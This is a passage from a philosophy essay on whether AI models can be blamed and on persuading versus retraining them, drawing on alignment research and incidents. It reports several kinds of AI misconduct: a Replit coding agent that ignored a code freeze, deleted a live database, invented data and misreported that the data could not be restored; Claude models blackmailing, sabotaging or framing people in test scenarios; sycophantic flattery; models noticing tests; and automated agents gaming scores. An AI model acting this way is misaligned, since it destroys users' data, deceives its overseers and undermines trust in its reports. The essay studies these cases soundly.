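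Champagne rejects this line of thought, which he finds in Tigard's description of views that treat holding someone responsible as more basic than being responsible. He imagines a tourist in China whom officials wrongly accuse of spying. The tourist says he knows nothing about a secret briefcase, but a spy would say the same, and over a billion people blame him. Their blame doesn't make him know where the briefcase is. Champagne concludes that being held responsible is not the same as being responsible.

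The example shows that people can be wrong about what somebody did or knew. But the tourist is a competent adult, so he is a fit target of blame who happens to be innocent. One could agree that the facts determine whether he is a spy and still think that a practice determines who can take part in it. Similarly, football players can't vote on whether the ball crossed the line, but crossing it counts as a goal only because of the rules.

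Brandom's own account raises a more serious difficulty, because it requires a participant to keep score as well as appear on other people's scorecards. A participant must track what it is entitled to claim, and keep or withdraw its claims accordingly. A model that gives up right answers under pressure does this badly, and so does an agent that leaves its attack in place after apologising. Most adults do it imperfectly too, so the models may just be weak participants, though "weak" doesn't describe very well a model that can keep score excellently within a single conversation and then loses the score when it ends.

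A second view is that language models are participants by courtesy, like a baby whose parents reply to its babbling as if it were conversation. Freiman and Miller, in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), similarly allow that a machine can make something like an assertion, but they don't treat it as equal to a human speaker. Sometimes the courtesy is a convenient way of dealing with a human. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When a British Columbia tribunal heard his case in 2024, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Butlin and Viebahn would call the chatbot's statement a proxy assertion, which a machine produces on behalf of people.

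MJ Rathbun's operator tried to avoid being anyone's proxy holder by telling the agent to respond without asking. That shouldn't work, because a newspaper that printed every letter unread would still have to answer for what it printed. The operator's anonymity was more effective, because it left Shambaugh unable to make anyone answer for the claims about him, though somebody ought to have.

Others hold that machines are outside the practice altogether. Champagne regards a robot's explanations as just another kind of output. Engineers can build a robot that performs a task on one set of principles and reports another, because the part that produces convincing explanations needn't be the part that performs the task. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr regards AI as a tool and warns that treating it as a moral agent makes it easier for its makers to dodge responsibility. *The Conflict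 Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) explains how that might happen. If an algorithm rejects a job applicant and then gives reasons, it seems like somebody who could have decided otherwise, and the applicant may blame it instead of the company that built it.

This is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't show that the algorithm can't take part. A government can hide behind a spokesman, who certainly takes part. Champagne's point about explanations is stronger, although people also give sincere explanations that have little to do with why they acted. Other people keep human explanations honest, to the extent that anything does, by remembering them and noticing when the speaker does something else.

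MJ Rathbun seems best described as a participant by courtesy. Its complaint that Shambaugh had found no fault in the code deserved an answer, because whether a point is fair doesn't depend on who makes it. But nobody could rely on its promise, and its apology bound neither the operator nor the models. Most of the reasons for this concern how people had set it up, so it would be much harder to deny full participation to a future agent with a lasting identity, a record it couldn't erase and the ability to stand firm against false accusations.

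A forward-looking theorist who adopts the practice condition can therefore exclude thermostats, spam filters and dogs, and explain why the agent is a harder case. An angry comment addressed to the agent is a challenge, unlike a smack on a dog's nose, so premise 2 may well be true of the agent. But it is unclear whether the challenge reaches anyone who can take it up.

### People who cannot argue

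Many people can't defend what they do in words. A stroke can cause aphasia, which takes away much of a person's ability to speak or understand speech. Some people with profound intellectual disabilities never learn to talk. Others can talk but freeze when anyone confronts them. Requiring that fit targets of blame be able to argue seems to exclude all of these people, while a glib machine comes close to qualifying.

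Part of the answer is that people can be excluded from blame without being excluded from morality. Nobody blames a newborn baby, but everyone agrees that people can wrong one. So it is kind to exempt somebody who really can't grasp what a complaint is about, and they keep all their claims on other people. But this doesn't help the man with aphasia. If he takes his brother's money and his family treats it as a symptom, he may feel more insulted than if they had argued with him.

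The man with aphasia shouldn't be exempt, because exchanging reasons doesn't require fluency, or even speech. He may understand that the money wasn't his. When his brother holds up the empty wallet, he can look away, hand the money back and leave the wallet alone after that. Each of these acts commits him to something. Brandom puts language at the centre of his account, and sentences are the easiest way to make a commitment precise. But this man has spent his life making commitments in words, and other people can usually work out what he would say.

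This is harder to apply to someone who has never had language. If a gesture can acknowledge a fault, Behdadi can ask why the visitor who backs away from Molly the dog acknowledges one, while Molly, who slinks away from an empty plate, doesn't. In the experiments on the guilty look, dogs looked just as guilty when they had done nothing, which suggests that the look doesn't acknowledge a fault. A woman with a severe intellectual disability may respond differently. If she hangs her head when she has broken a cup, but protests when her carer blames her for one that somebody else broke, she is distinguishing a fair charge from an unfair one, which is evidence that she is answering the charge and not just the carer's tone of voice.

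Some people will fail even this generous test, and the practice condition implies that nobody should blame them, which seems right. The test is harder for articulate machines to pass than a test of eloquence would be. A woman who shakes her head at a false accusation has defended something she was entitled to, while a chatbot that replies with three polite paragraphs of apology has not.

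## One model corrected by argument and by retraining: persuasion and causal intervention

A chatbot that apologises too readily may also praise too readily. Suppose Leo tells a language model that he plans to mortgage his house to open a café on a street where three cafés have closed in two years. The model calls the plan bold and inspiring. It responds to most bad plans this way, and its developers want it to stop.

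The model's developers could explain to it why flattery harms people, or they could change it without explaining anything. That difference suggests another reply to the overextension objection. Turning a thermostat's dial changes what it does without giving it a reason. Leo's brother-in-law also praised the plan, and blaming him would give him a reason to stop, namely that Leo trusts his opinion and may lose the house. So a forward-looking theorist might amend premise 1 to count only improvements that happen because the target understands a reason. The theorist could also reject premise 2, arguing that a correction that offers no reason isn't blame.

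A language model puts this reply under strain, because its developers can correct the same fault by either route.

### Four ways to stop the flattery

The developers could explain the problem in conversation. One of them writes, "People take your praise as evidence that a plan is sound. Leo may lose his house because of it." The model's next answer mentions the three closed cafés, but the correction is only in-context, so the flattery returns in the next conversation. The content of the reason can affect the answer, because the model works from the words in the conversation.

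They could instead fine-tune the model on essays about why flattery harms people who are about to take a risk. Content matters here too, since essays with a different message would change the weights differently. But the software adjusts the weights whether or not the argument is good, without the model assessing it first.

A third method is to reward better answers. The model writes two replies to Leo, a rater gives the flattering one 2 out of 10 and the candid one 9, and the training software makes candid replies like the second more likely. The rater may have a good reason for these scores, but the software receives only the numbers, so a rater who gave the same scores out of dislike for cafés could have produced the same adjustment.

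Finally, the developers could alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from a text to an answer. They would record these numbers while the model is flattering people and again while it is being candid, then subtract the candid average from the flattering one. If there were only two numbers instead of thousands, and they averaged (5, 2) during flattery and (1, 2) during candour, the difference would be (4, 0). When the software subtracts this difference as the model answers, activations of (6, 3) become (2, 3), and the reply should be less flattering. The developers give the model no reason to change. Its weights stay the same, so the flattery returns when the software stops subtracting.

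Explaining something to the model and altering its activations both leave its weights unchanged, so the difference between giving a reason and bypassing one isn't how long the change lasts. It also doesn't depend on whether the developers use words, because a string of gibberish that happened to make the model candid wouldn't be an argument.

### Persuasion is also a cause

Persuading the model with an explanation causes it to change, just as the other methods do, even if the explanation also gives it a reason. When a doctor persuades a smoker to quit, sound waves reach the smoker's ears and her brain changes, and if it hadn't changed she would still be smoking.

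Whether a doctor has persuaded a smoker to dislike cigarettes depends on how the change came about. If she understood what smoking does to lungs and counted that against cigarettes, the doctor persuaded her. If a hypnotist gave her the same aversion, the change didn't depend on her understanding any reason against smoking. She may still act on the aversion deliberately, by throwing away her lighter and avoiding the smokers at work. So a desire can guide someone's conduct in the normal way even if her judgement played no part in producing it.

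Most real persuasion combines reasons with other influences. The doctor's white coat probably helps, and so does a frightening photograph. A threat also works because the target understands a reason, but the reason is only that something unpleasant will happen to him. Jefferson would not think this enough, as with the liar who stops only because he fears being caught.

### The pill in the coffee

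Ordinary judgments about responsibility seem to follow this distinction. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven online experiments, each with 480 participants in the United States. The experiments used six stories in which one party's action leads another to cause someone's death.

In one story, Cedric is having breakfast outside a Manhattan bistro, and a tourist at the top of a skyscraper wants him dead. In one version, the tourist drops a nut into a nearby businessman's coffee, knowing that the businessman would sooner kill someone than be scalded and will jump up and knock the table into Cedric. In another version, the tourist drops in a pill containing a drug that makes the businessman want to kill.

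Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the businessman was morally responsible, acted freely, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. They varied the tourist's part from one experiment to the next, to find out which feature of manipulation excuses the person manipulated. These are the averages over all six stories when the second person meant to kill:

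| What the first person did in addition | Responsibility of the second person without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended the second person's action, beyond foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intended the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Bypassed the second person's reasoning, for example with a drug | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Only bypassing brought the average below 4, the middle of the scale. On the question about blame alone, it lowered the rating from 5.30 to 3.61.

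Some of the smaller effects may not be due to manipulation. Participants also held the tourist less responsible when the businessman meant to kill, although the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. People seem to divide responsibility between two parties who want the same death. But bypassing lowered the businessman's rating much more than anything about the businessman lowered the tourist's, so bypassing itself appears to reduce responsibility.

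The stories differ in another way that might explain part of the result. A man who would rather kill a stranger than be scalded was dangerous before the tourist came along, whereas the man who drank the drug may have been kind. Participants may have been asking whether the killing showed what each man was really like. Murray and Lombrozo mention that Chandra Sripada explained some earlier findings this way.

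Even if we accept the result, it concerns blameworthiness for only one act. The drugged businessman is still a fit target of blame, and once he is sober his wife can blame him for forgetting her birthday. Similarly, if retraining bypasses a model's grasp of reasons, that may excuse the model for what it does as a result, but it doesn't follow that the model is unfit for blame altogether.

### Would a bad argument have worked as well?

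We can't tell from the developers' method alone whether the model changed because it understood a reason. One test is to replace the good argument with a bad one. Suppose the model praises 60 out of 100 bad plans, but only 10 after a developer explains the harm. The developer then starts a fresh conversation and gives an equally long and stern explanation that makes no sense, such as that flattery is wrong because cafés contain chairs. If the model now praises 12 plans, the bad argument has reduced praise by 48 plans, compared with 50 for the good one, so the sternness caused nearly all of the change. If it praises 50, the bad argument has reduced praise by only 10 plans, so the content of the good one mattered.

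Another test is whether the change extends to new cases that the reason covers, but not to cases it doesn't. The reason was that people rely on praise when deciding whether to take a risk. This applies to a singer about to quit her job to go on tour, even though nobody mentioned singers. It doesn't apply to a grandmother who asks what is nice about a drawing that is already on her fridge. If the model becomes cold about the drawing too, it has learned a tone without learning the reason for it.

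A being that grasps reasons should also be able to reject bad ones. A developer could test this by telling the model to praise every plan because nobody who receives praise ever goes bankrupt, and seeing whether it objects. The test is especially important for a model that flatters, because a flatterer is likely to agree even when told that he flatters too much. If the model accepts the developer's explanation, it may just be flattering the developer again.

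A confident voice sways most people, and some who learn to be candid about business plans become tiresomely candid about drawings too. The tests can therefore show only how much a change depended on a reason.

### The same examples under a different instruction

Experiments on a training method called inoculation prompting come close to the test with the bad argument, and one of them involves a behavior similar to flattery. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which a user proposes an answer. In each example, the model praises the user, confirms the answer and then works through the problem. The user is always right, so the examples contain no false praise, but the model also learns to agree with users who are wrong.

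The researchers repeated the training with a sentence added to each problem, telling the model that the user was correct or that it should behave as if he were. They removed the sentence after training. Most of these added sentences made the trained model less likely to agree with wrong answers, which seems the opposite of what one would expect.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, suggests an explanation. The added sentence makes the examples less surprising to the model, so training changes the model's general habits less. In one experiment, the examples were answers in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training text included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model still often wrote in capitals, but in English.

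The content of the added sentence matters. In the arithmetic experiment, "Answer in English" helped little. Tan and colleagues also trained models on computer code with hidden security flaws, which can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Adding a sentence saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors largely prevented this, but a placebo with almost the same wording and no mention of errors did not. In another experiment, they taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an association worked only after the model had learned it, so the effect depended on what the model had learned the words to mean.

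But an instruction's meaning can matter even when the instruction isn't a reason. The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" protected models from becoming malicious, though it contains no argument against malice. A teacher who tells her class to spend ten minutes pretending to be rude changes what the children learn from the exercise, but she hasn't argued for good manners. A change counts as persuasion only if it matters whether what the speaker says supports the conclusion.

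Small differences in wording also had effects that no difference in reasons could explain. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond", though the two give the model practically the same instruction.

These experiments also show why the test with new cases has to check where a change stops. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it gave more malicious answers about other things. Liking bad recorder music is no reason to wish anybody harm, so the spread of the change far beyond the training examples was not evidence that the model had grasped a reason.

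### Training on reasons and training on behaviour

Anthropic researchers provided a more direct comparison when they tried to stop the blackmail they had found in their own models. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of fictional scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average.

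They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the model had behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then produced new transcripts by giving the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI, and deleted those instructions before training. The model behaved well in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when repeated with 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the number of transcripts alone didn't explain the difference.

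Next they tried examples much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test had brought the rate to about 1 per cent (a token is a word or part of one). Training on three million tokens of advice achieved the same improvement, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

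This is good evidence that the change extended to new cases, because the model was trained on giving advice to other people and then behaved better when it had to act itself. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

The study also contains something like the test with the bad argument. Before training on the advice, the researchers had a model rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When they skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than before any training. So training on advice about the same dilemmas helped little unless the answers were good. But the rewriting may have changed what the answers recommended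 as well as the reasons they gave. A cleaner experiment would keep every recommendation and replace only the reasons with bad ones of equal length.

The reasons in these transcripts were also explanations addressed to the user. The transcripts show that training a model to *write* good reasons improves what it does, but not whether it acts on those reasons. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a related difficulty with models they had trained to reason from a written specification that prohibited covert actions and explained the principles behind the ban. The models took fewer covert actions after the training but remarked more often that they might be in a test, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with the principles.

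Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The researchers worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without internalising it. Models that remembered more of it generally behaved better too, so the researchers concluded that the models had "somewhat" internalised it. That is a fair reading, but the models sometimes answered differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, which could also happen if they knew the constitution's views without sharing them.

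Developers also can't tell just by reading a lesson how widely it will change a model's behaviour. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour with respect to others, across 66 values. The model's activations while it was applying the values predicted these effects significantly better than written descriptions of the values did. If a model learned exactly what a description states, we might expect the description to predict the effects better.

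It is also not enough for a model's behaviour to match the reasons it gives. *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes that models often fail to follow principles they state, and describes a form of training that can change either the behaviour to fit the principle or the explanation to fit the behaviour. Changing the behaviour might produce a model that says flattery is harmful and stops flattering Leo. Changing the explanation might produce one that keeps flattering him but admits that it praises most plans. This second model is honest, but its explanation came after the habit and had no part in forming it. People do this too, when they think of a principle to justify what they were going to do anyway.

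### Design as covert manipulation

Even if a particular change to a model doesn't bypass its grasp of reasons, other training gave it whatever grasp it has. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that this origin in training excuses machines from responsibility for everything they do.

Courtenage begins with three conditions for responsibility: control over one's actions, aiming at what one does, and knowing what harm will follow. A machine might seem to meet the last two, since it represents the world and a goal, and its designers can give it a concept of harm. But he thinks that ranking its options and choosing one isn't enough for control, because of how the machine came by the values it uses to rank them.

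Courtenage distinguishes between limiting someone's options and limiting his ability to choose. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly prevents Y from doing anything that would spare Z. If Y wants to hurt Z anyway and decides to steal Z's money, Y can still be responsible, because X only blocked options that Y didn't want. But suppose X implants beliefs and desires in Y so that Y can't conceive of doing anything except hurting Z. Y then does what he wants and feels free, but Courtenage thinks Y isn't responsible, because X decided what Y would want. The philosopher Robert Kane called this kind of manipulation covert nonconstraining control.

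Courtenage argues that design does the same to a machine. Designers build a machine to achieve a goal of their own and need assurance that it will, so they fix its goals and how it chooses. A program that classifies faces can't stop on the grounds that it disagrees with the method. The machine is as unaware of this influence as Y is, so it has a permanent excuse.

People hold companies responsible even though companies also have designers. Courtenage answers that a company's will depends partly on its human members, whose wills its founders didn't design. A board can decide to care about rivers even if the founder cared only about selling paint. He concludes that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total.

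He also considers machines that choose partly at random or rewrite their own code. Randomness doesn't help, because the designers decided that the machine should act on random results. Rewriting its code doesn't help either, because the machine can judge its old code only by standards that come from that code.

This argument is broader than Gudmunsen's, which makes an exception for a machine that evolved without anybody choosing its values. It would also undermine the reply from persuasion. If the model accepts the point about Leo's house, it does so only because its developers gave it a concern for users, so their manipulation would also explain why it was persuaded.

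One weakness is that manipulation normally happens to someone who already exists. The drug bypassed the businessman's judgement and desires, but the model had none to bypass before its training. This doesn't settle the matter. Mele imagined a goddess who assembles a zygote so that the man it grows into will perform a certain deed thirty years later. Some philosophers think her plan excuses him, even though he didn't exist yet and so had no judgement to bypass. Others say he is as responsible as anyone conceived without a plan, because he reasons just as well.

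### The reply from upbringing

A simpler reply is that every child's values also come from somebody else. Jane's father taught her what counts as a good reason for hitting people. If she now examines her upbringing and decides he was too strict about computer games, she is using standards she got largely from him. Courtenage's argument about machines that rewrite their own code would apply equally to her. Yet nobody thinks she will still be excused at thirty because her parents taught her right from wrong.

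People also learn to respond to reasons partly under pressure. Jefferson cites McGeer and Pettit, who argue that having to justify ourselves to others, or just imagining how they would react, helps support our moral agency. A child may first look for reasons because her father is waiting for one. Arguments aren't supposed to work through that kind of pressure, but the pressure doesn't make her later reasons worthless.

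Courtenage accepts a version of this reply. He cites Garnett, who argues that people can be free enough to be responsible for themselves despite the influence of educators, if that influence stays below some threshold. Courtenage suggests that a weak enough design might likewise leave a machine free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot whose designers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. He doesn't say where the threshold lies.

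Developers only partly control how a language model turns out. Its first training uses text by a vast number of people who disagreed about nearly everything, and no engineer decided what each page would teach it. The model that became malicious after learning to like recorder solos suggests that developers control the results less closely than the word "design" implies. Courtenage says of companies that manipulation excuses only when it is total. If the same is true of language models, this limited control is some reason to deny that manipulation excuses everything they do. But developers choose the text, and they also fine-tune the model towards particular values. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results with instructions to object openly to unjust rules and then leave the decision to humans. The model's objections are weaker evidence of its independence because its developers trained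 it both to object and to give way. Jane's father also taught her to argue with him, but he had less control over when she would give way.

Parents also can't redo an upbringing. If Jane persuades herself at sixteen that her father is wrong about something, he can argue with her or stop her allowance, but he can't return her to how she was the day before. Developers can restore a model to an earlier version. If the flattering model accepted a good argument that its developers' policy was harmful, they could also retrain it until it no longer found the argument convincing.

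This is a large difference, but how much it matters depends on whether anyone uses the power. In Courtenage's example, Y can be responsible when X is ready to interfere but doesn't need to. A developer who could overwrite the model's judgement but hasn't is in the same position as X. Once he does overwrite it, he bears much more of the responsibility for what the model does next, as the tourist does for Cedric's death.

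### What the distinction can carry

Whether a model is fit for blame, then, depends on whether it is open to reasons. Being open to retraining as well doesn't make it unfit, any more than being open to drugs makes a businessman unfit. Thermostats and spam filters aren't open to reasons, so the reply excludes them, however well correction works. Whether a language model is open to reasons depends on how it does in the tests, and the evidence is mixed. Training on well-reasoned advice improves its conduct in situations very different from those in the advice, as one would expect if it had understood the reasoning. But replacing one word with a near synonym can undo much of the effect of an instruction, which is hard to explain if the model is responding to reasons.

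However, the reply still needs a capacity condition such as reasons-responsiveness or normative competence, because a change can work through the target's grasp of a reason only if the target can grasp reasons. That condition determines which targets are fit for blame, and the distinction between persuading and bypassing helps identify which corrections of a fit target could count as blame. The developer's remark about Leo's house could count if it changed the model's behavior because it was true and relevant, but a score of 2 out of 10 couldn't, even if it stopped the flattery overnight.

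Training a model on essays about flattery is harder to classify as either persuasion or causal intervention. The reasons in the essays shape the result, but the model can't dispute them while training changes its weights. Similarly, a child who memorizes a catechism hasn't yet been persuaded of anything, though she may later come to understand what she learned. The essays might likewise equip a model to be persuaded later without persuading it during training.

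## A coding agent that deleted a database: whether blame is ever the best way to correct a machine

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, so when it does something wrong they can only tell it so. Jason Lemkin did this many times in July 2025 while building an app for SaaStr, the community he runs for people in the software business. He was using Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs programs from instructions in ordinary English.

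### Nine days with Replit's agent

According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin at first called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, and he ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. By the eighth day he was complaining that the agent hid faults by inventing data and reports. He had it write him an apology email, which he thought contained more lies or half-truths, according to Tom's Hardware.

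On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. He reported on SaaStr that the loss included 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and that "This was a catastrophic failure on my part" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It also wrote that the data could not be recovered, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked.

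Most of this story comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which holds an app's live data. He wrote that this should never be possible. Lemkin's much-repeated claim that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters is less certain. On SaaStr he connects the warnings with the freeze, but The Register quotes him on them just after describing a different fault, a database of 4,000 fictional people.

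### What the reprimands did and what the engineering did

The agent apologized on the eighth day but still deleted the database on the ninth. On 20 July, after the agent had confessed to the deletion, Lemkin tried to freeze the code again, and by his account the agent broke the new freeze within seconds. His reprimands changed what the agent wrote about its conduct, but there is no sign that they changed how it acted.

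This is only one man's experience, and nobody knows what the agent would have done if he had said nothing. Some of his complaints may also have been missing from the text the model was working from when it next went wrong. But no reprimand could have fixed two of the causes. The app used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so an experiment could destroy real records. The agent also gave him false information about the rollback. TechTarget reports Masad saying that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs" at the time, and scolding it couldn't supply them.

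Within 72 hours of the incident, Masad announced that Replit would separate test data from live data, improve its restore function, give the agent the missing documentation and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the database separation was still in beta when the company introduced it.

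Replit now separates the test and live databases as standard. According to its current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can usually read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the agent's changes to the test database's structure, including deleted tables, to the live one. But the software flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user to approve them. Lemkin had relied on the agent to obey a rule against touching live data, and the new arrangement removes most ways of breaking that rule.

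### The dominance argument

A tool is dominated if some available alternative is at least as good in every relevant respect and better in at least one. If two trains leave together, cost the same and are equally comfortable, but one arrives an hour earlier, the slower train is dominated, and nobody who just wants to get there has a reason to take it. The Replit case suggests that blame may be a dominated tool for correcting machines.

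1. Only its good effects can justify blame.
2. Whatever improvement blame could produce in a machine, its developers could produce at least as well, and in some respect better, by changing its permissions, instructions or weights.
3. Nobody has reason to use a dominated tool.
4. So nobody has reason to blame a machine.

This gives forward-looking theorists a new answer to the overextension objection. They can amend premise 1 of the objection so that the good effects of blaming something count only when no available alternative would do better. The amended premise excludes spam filters and coding agents without a capacity condition, so no one has to decide whether they respond to reasons or understand morality.

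*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, starts from the opposite position but comes close to this argument. It defends punishing future military robots that can respond to moral criticism, partly because punishment would teach them what not to do. But near the end it asks why engineers shouldn't build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, and it concedes that engineers might design robots that nobody needs to punish.

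Premise 2 is the one that needs checking, and an invented example helps show what it requires. Suppose 1,000 copies of a coding agent each serve one customer. Every month, each copy does ten tasks in which it could wrongly delete data, and it does so in 2 per cent of them, which makes 200 wrongful deletions a month in total. The illustrative figures below cover one month.

| | Cost | Deletions per 100 risky tasks afterwards | Copies affected | Deletions prevented |
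|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprimand by one customer | $5 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | $5,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Permission change | $20,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |

The reprimand costs a few minutes of the customer's time. It affects only her copy, whose expected deletions fall from 0.2 to 0.1. (Halving the rate is generous, given what happened to Lemkin.)

A single reprimand costs much less than either alternative, so on these figures it isn't dominated. It also costs less than the permission change for each deletion prevented, at $50 against $100. But the company has to consider all its customers. If every customer reprimanded their copy, the reprimands would cost $5,000 in total and prevent 100 deletions. Fine-tuning would cost the same, affect the same number of copies and prevent 150 deletions, so it dominates a thousand reprimands. Customers would also have to repeat the reprimands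 in later conversations. Spending another $15,000 on the permission change would prevent 50 more deletions in the first month alone, at $300 each, which is a low price if the data took months to collect.

### Shouting and telling

For a single customer, the closest alternative to a reprimand is a calm instruction. "You useless thing, I told you not to touch the live database" and "Don't touch the live database" take about the same time to type and reach the same copy of the model. If both worked equally well, the calm instruction would be better only if the reprimand had some other drawback, such as upsetting the customer. If anger made the model more careful, the reprimand might be her best option.

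The research gives little support for expressing anger at a model. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) tested how adding emotional remarks to prompts affected a language model's accuracy. Angry remarks written by people lowered accuracy by about 0.1 per cent, while encouraging ones raised it by about 2.2 per cent. The paper suggests that a model may sacrifice accuracy to please a user who seems frustrated, but a change of 0.1 per cent is too small to need much explanation. It concludes that the value of emotional prompts for accuracy "remains uncertain".

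A small average effect can hide larger effects on particular questions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that being polite to a model sometimes improved its performance and sometimes lowered it, and that the direction was hard to predict. A customer who gets a better result by shouting at a model therefore has little reason to expect shouting to work the next time.

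A customer who presses an agent hard about a mistake may also do harm, by pushing it to abandon something it had right. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested how well three small models held on to facts under pressure from differently worded messages. Depending on the wording, the rate at which one of the models abandoned facts it knew ranged from 22.2 percentage points below the rate for a standard message to 8.3 points above it.

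*Under Pressure* (2026) gave small models a programming task that they could not complete honestly, then sent them follow-up messages in eight emotional styles. It reports measurable shifts in their behavior. However, the calm message asked for the most truthful answer, while the pressure message called a narrow shortcut acceptable. That permission might itself have led models to cut more corners, so we can't tell from this design how much of the difference was due to tone.

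None of these studies tested whether a reprimand stops a coding agent from deleting things. Evidence from Replit suggests that the timing of an instruction matters a good deal. ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* summarises the company's finding that rules given at the start of a long session lose influence because so much other text comes between them and the decision. Replit tried having its software insert a short reminder just before the model's next step. In an early test, the agent ran 15 per cent more tools in each round when a reminder to use several at once was placed there than when the same guidance appeared elsewhere in the text.

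This may help explain why some users repeat instructions. In the forum thread *Replit agent has a serious flaw in over-riding instructions*, one user describes often having to remind the agent of coding standards that were already in its instruction file. An angry message would put the rule back near the end of the text, where it might well have an effect. A polite message would do the same, and software can insert one automatically at the right moment.

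### How well retraining works

The invented table was based on the assumption that fine-tuning would cut deletions by three quarters. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence about what retraining can really achieve and how few resources it needs. In the study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to retrain other models that each had one of ten faults, including flattering users, deceiving them, making unsupported claims and hiding uncertainty.

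Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent could then see what the others had tried and propose something better. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

The score measures how much of the gap between a model's original result and a perfect result a method closes. If a model scores 0.60 on a test before training and 0.70 afterwards, the method has closed (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25 of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of several tests with a geometric mean. A method that closed 0.4 of the gap on one test and 0.1 on another would get the square root of 0.4 × 0.1, which is 0.2. A method that closed none of the gap on either one of the tests would get 0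 overall. This discourages agents from fixing a fault in one setting and ignoring it elsewhere.

The agents reduced all ten faults. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Retraining was also cheap, at about $4 an hour for each agent. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors or the people who built the tests.

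But the full system reduced flattery without removing it, closing only 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap in two runs. Most of the experiments also used small models. In an early study of a large model, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent in an audit covering all ten faults. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

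Retraining can have side effects too. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one fault can worsen another, so in the large-model study they rejected any method that made other faults significantly worse. They also rejected methods that damaged general ability, but they tested only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, so a model might have become worse at something else without anyone noticing.

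The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent), mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score by chance. The researchers excluded those attempts from the results, as the dominance argument implies they should. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on AI safety could look convincing and still contain systematic mistakes that no one catches, even if no agent was trying to cheat. Developers would then believe they had corrected a model when they hadn't.

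### Who has which tools

Premise 2 is about what developers could do, but Lemkin wasn't a developer of the agent. He couldn't retrain it or change the permissions that Replit's system gave it, so the fact that developers could do so doesn't make his own options pointless. He could reprimand the agent, instruct it calmly, restore the data, complain to the company or stop using the service. The case against reprimanding it therefore depends on how a reprimand compares with calm instruction and a complaint to the company, not with fine-tuning.

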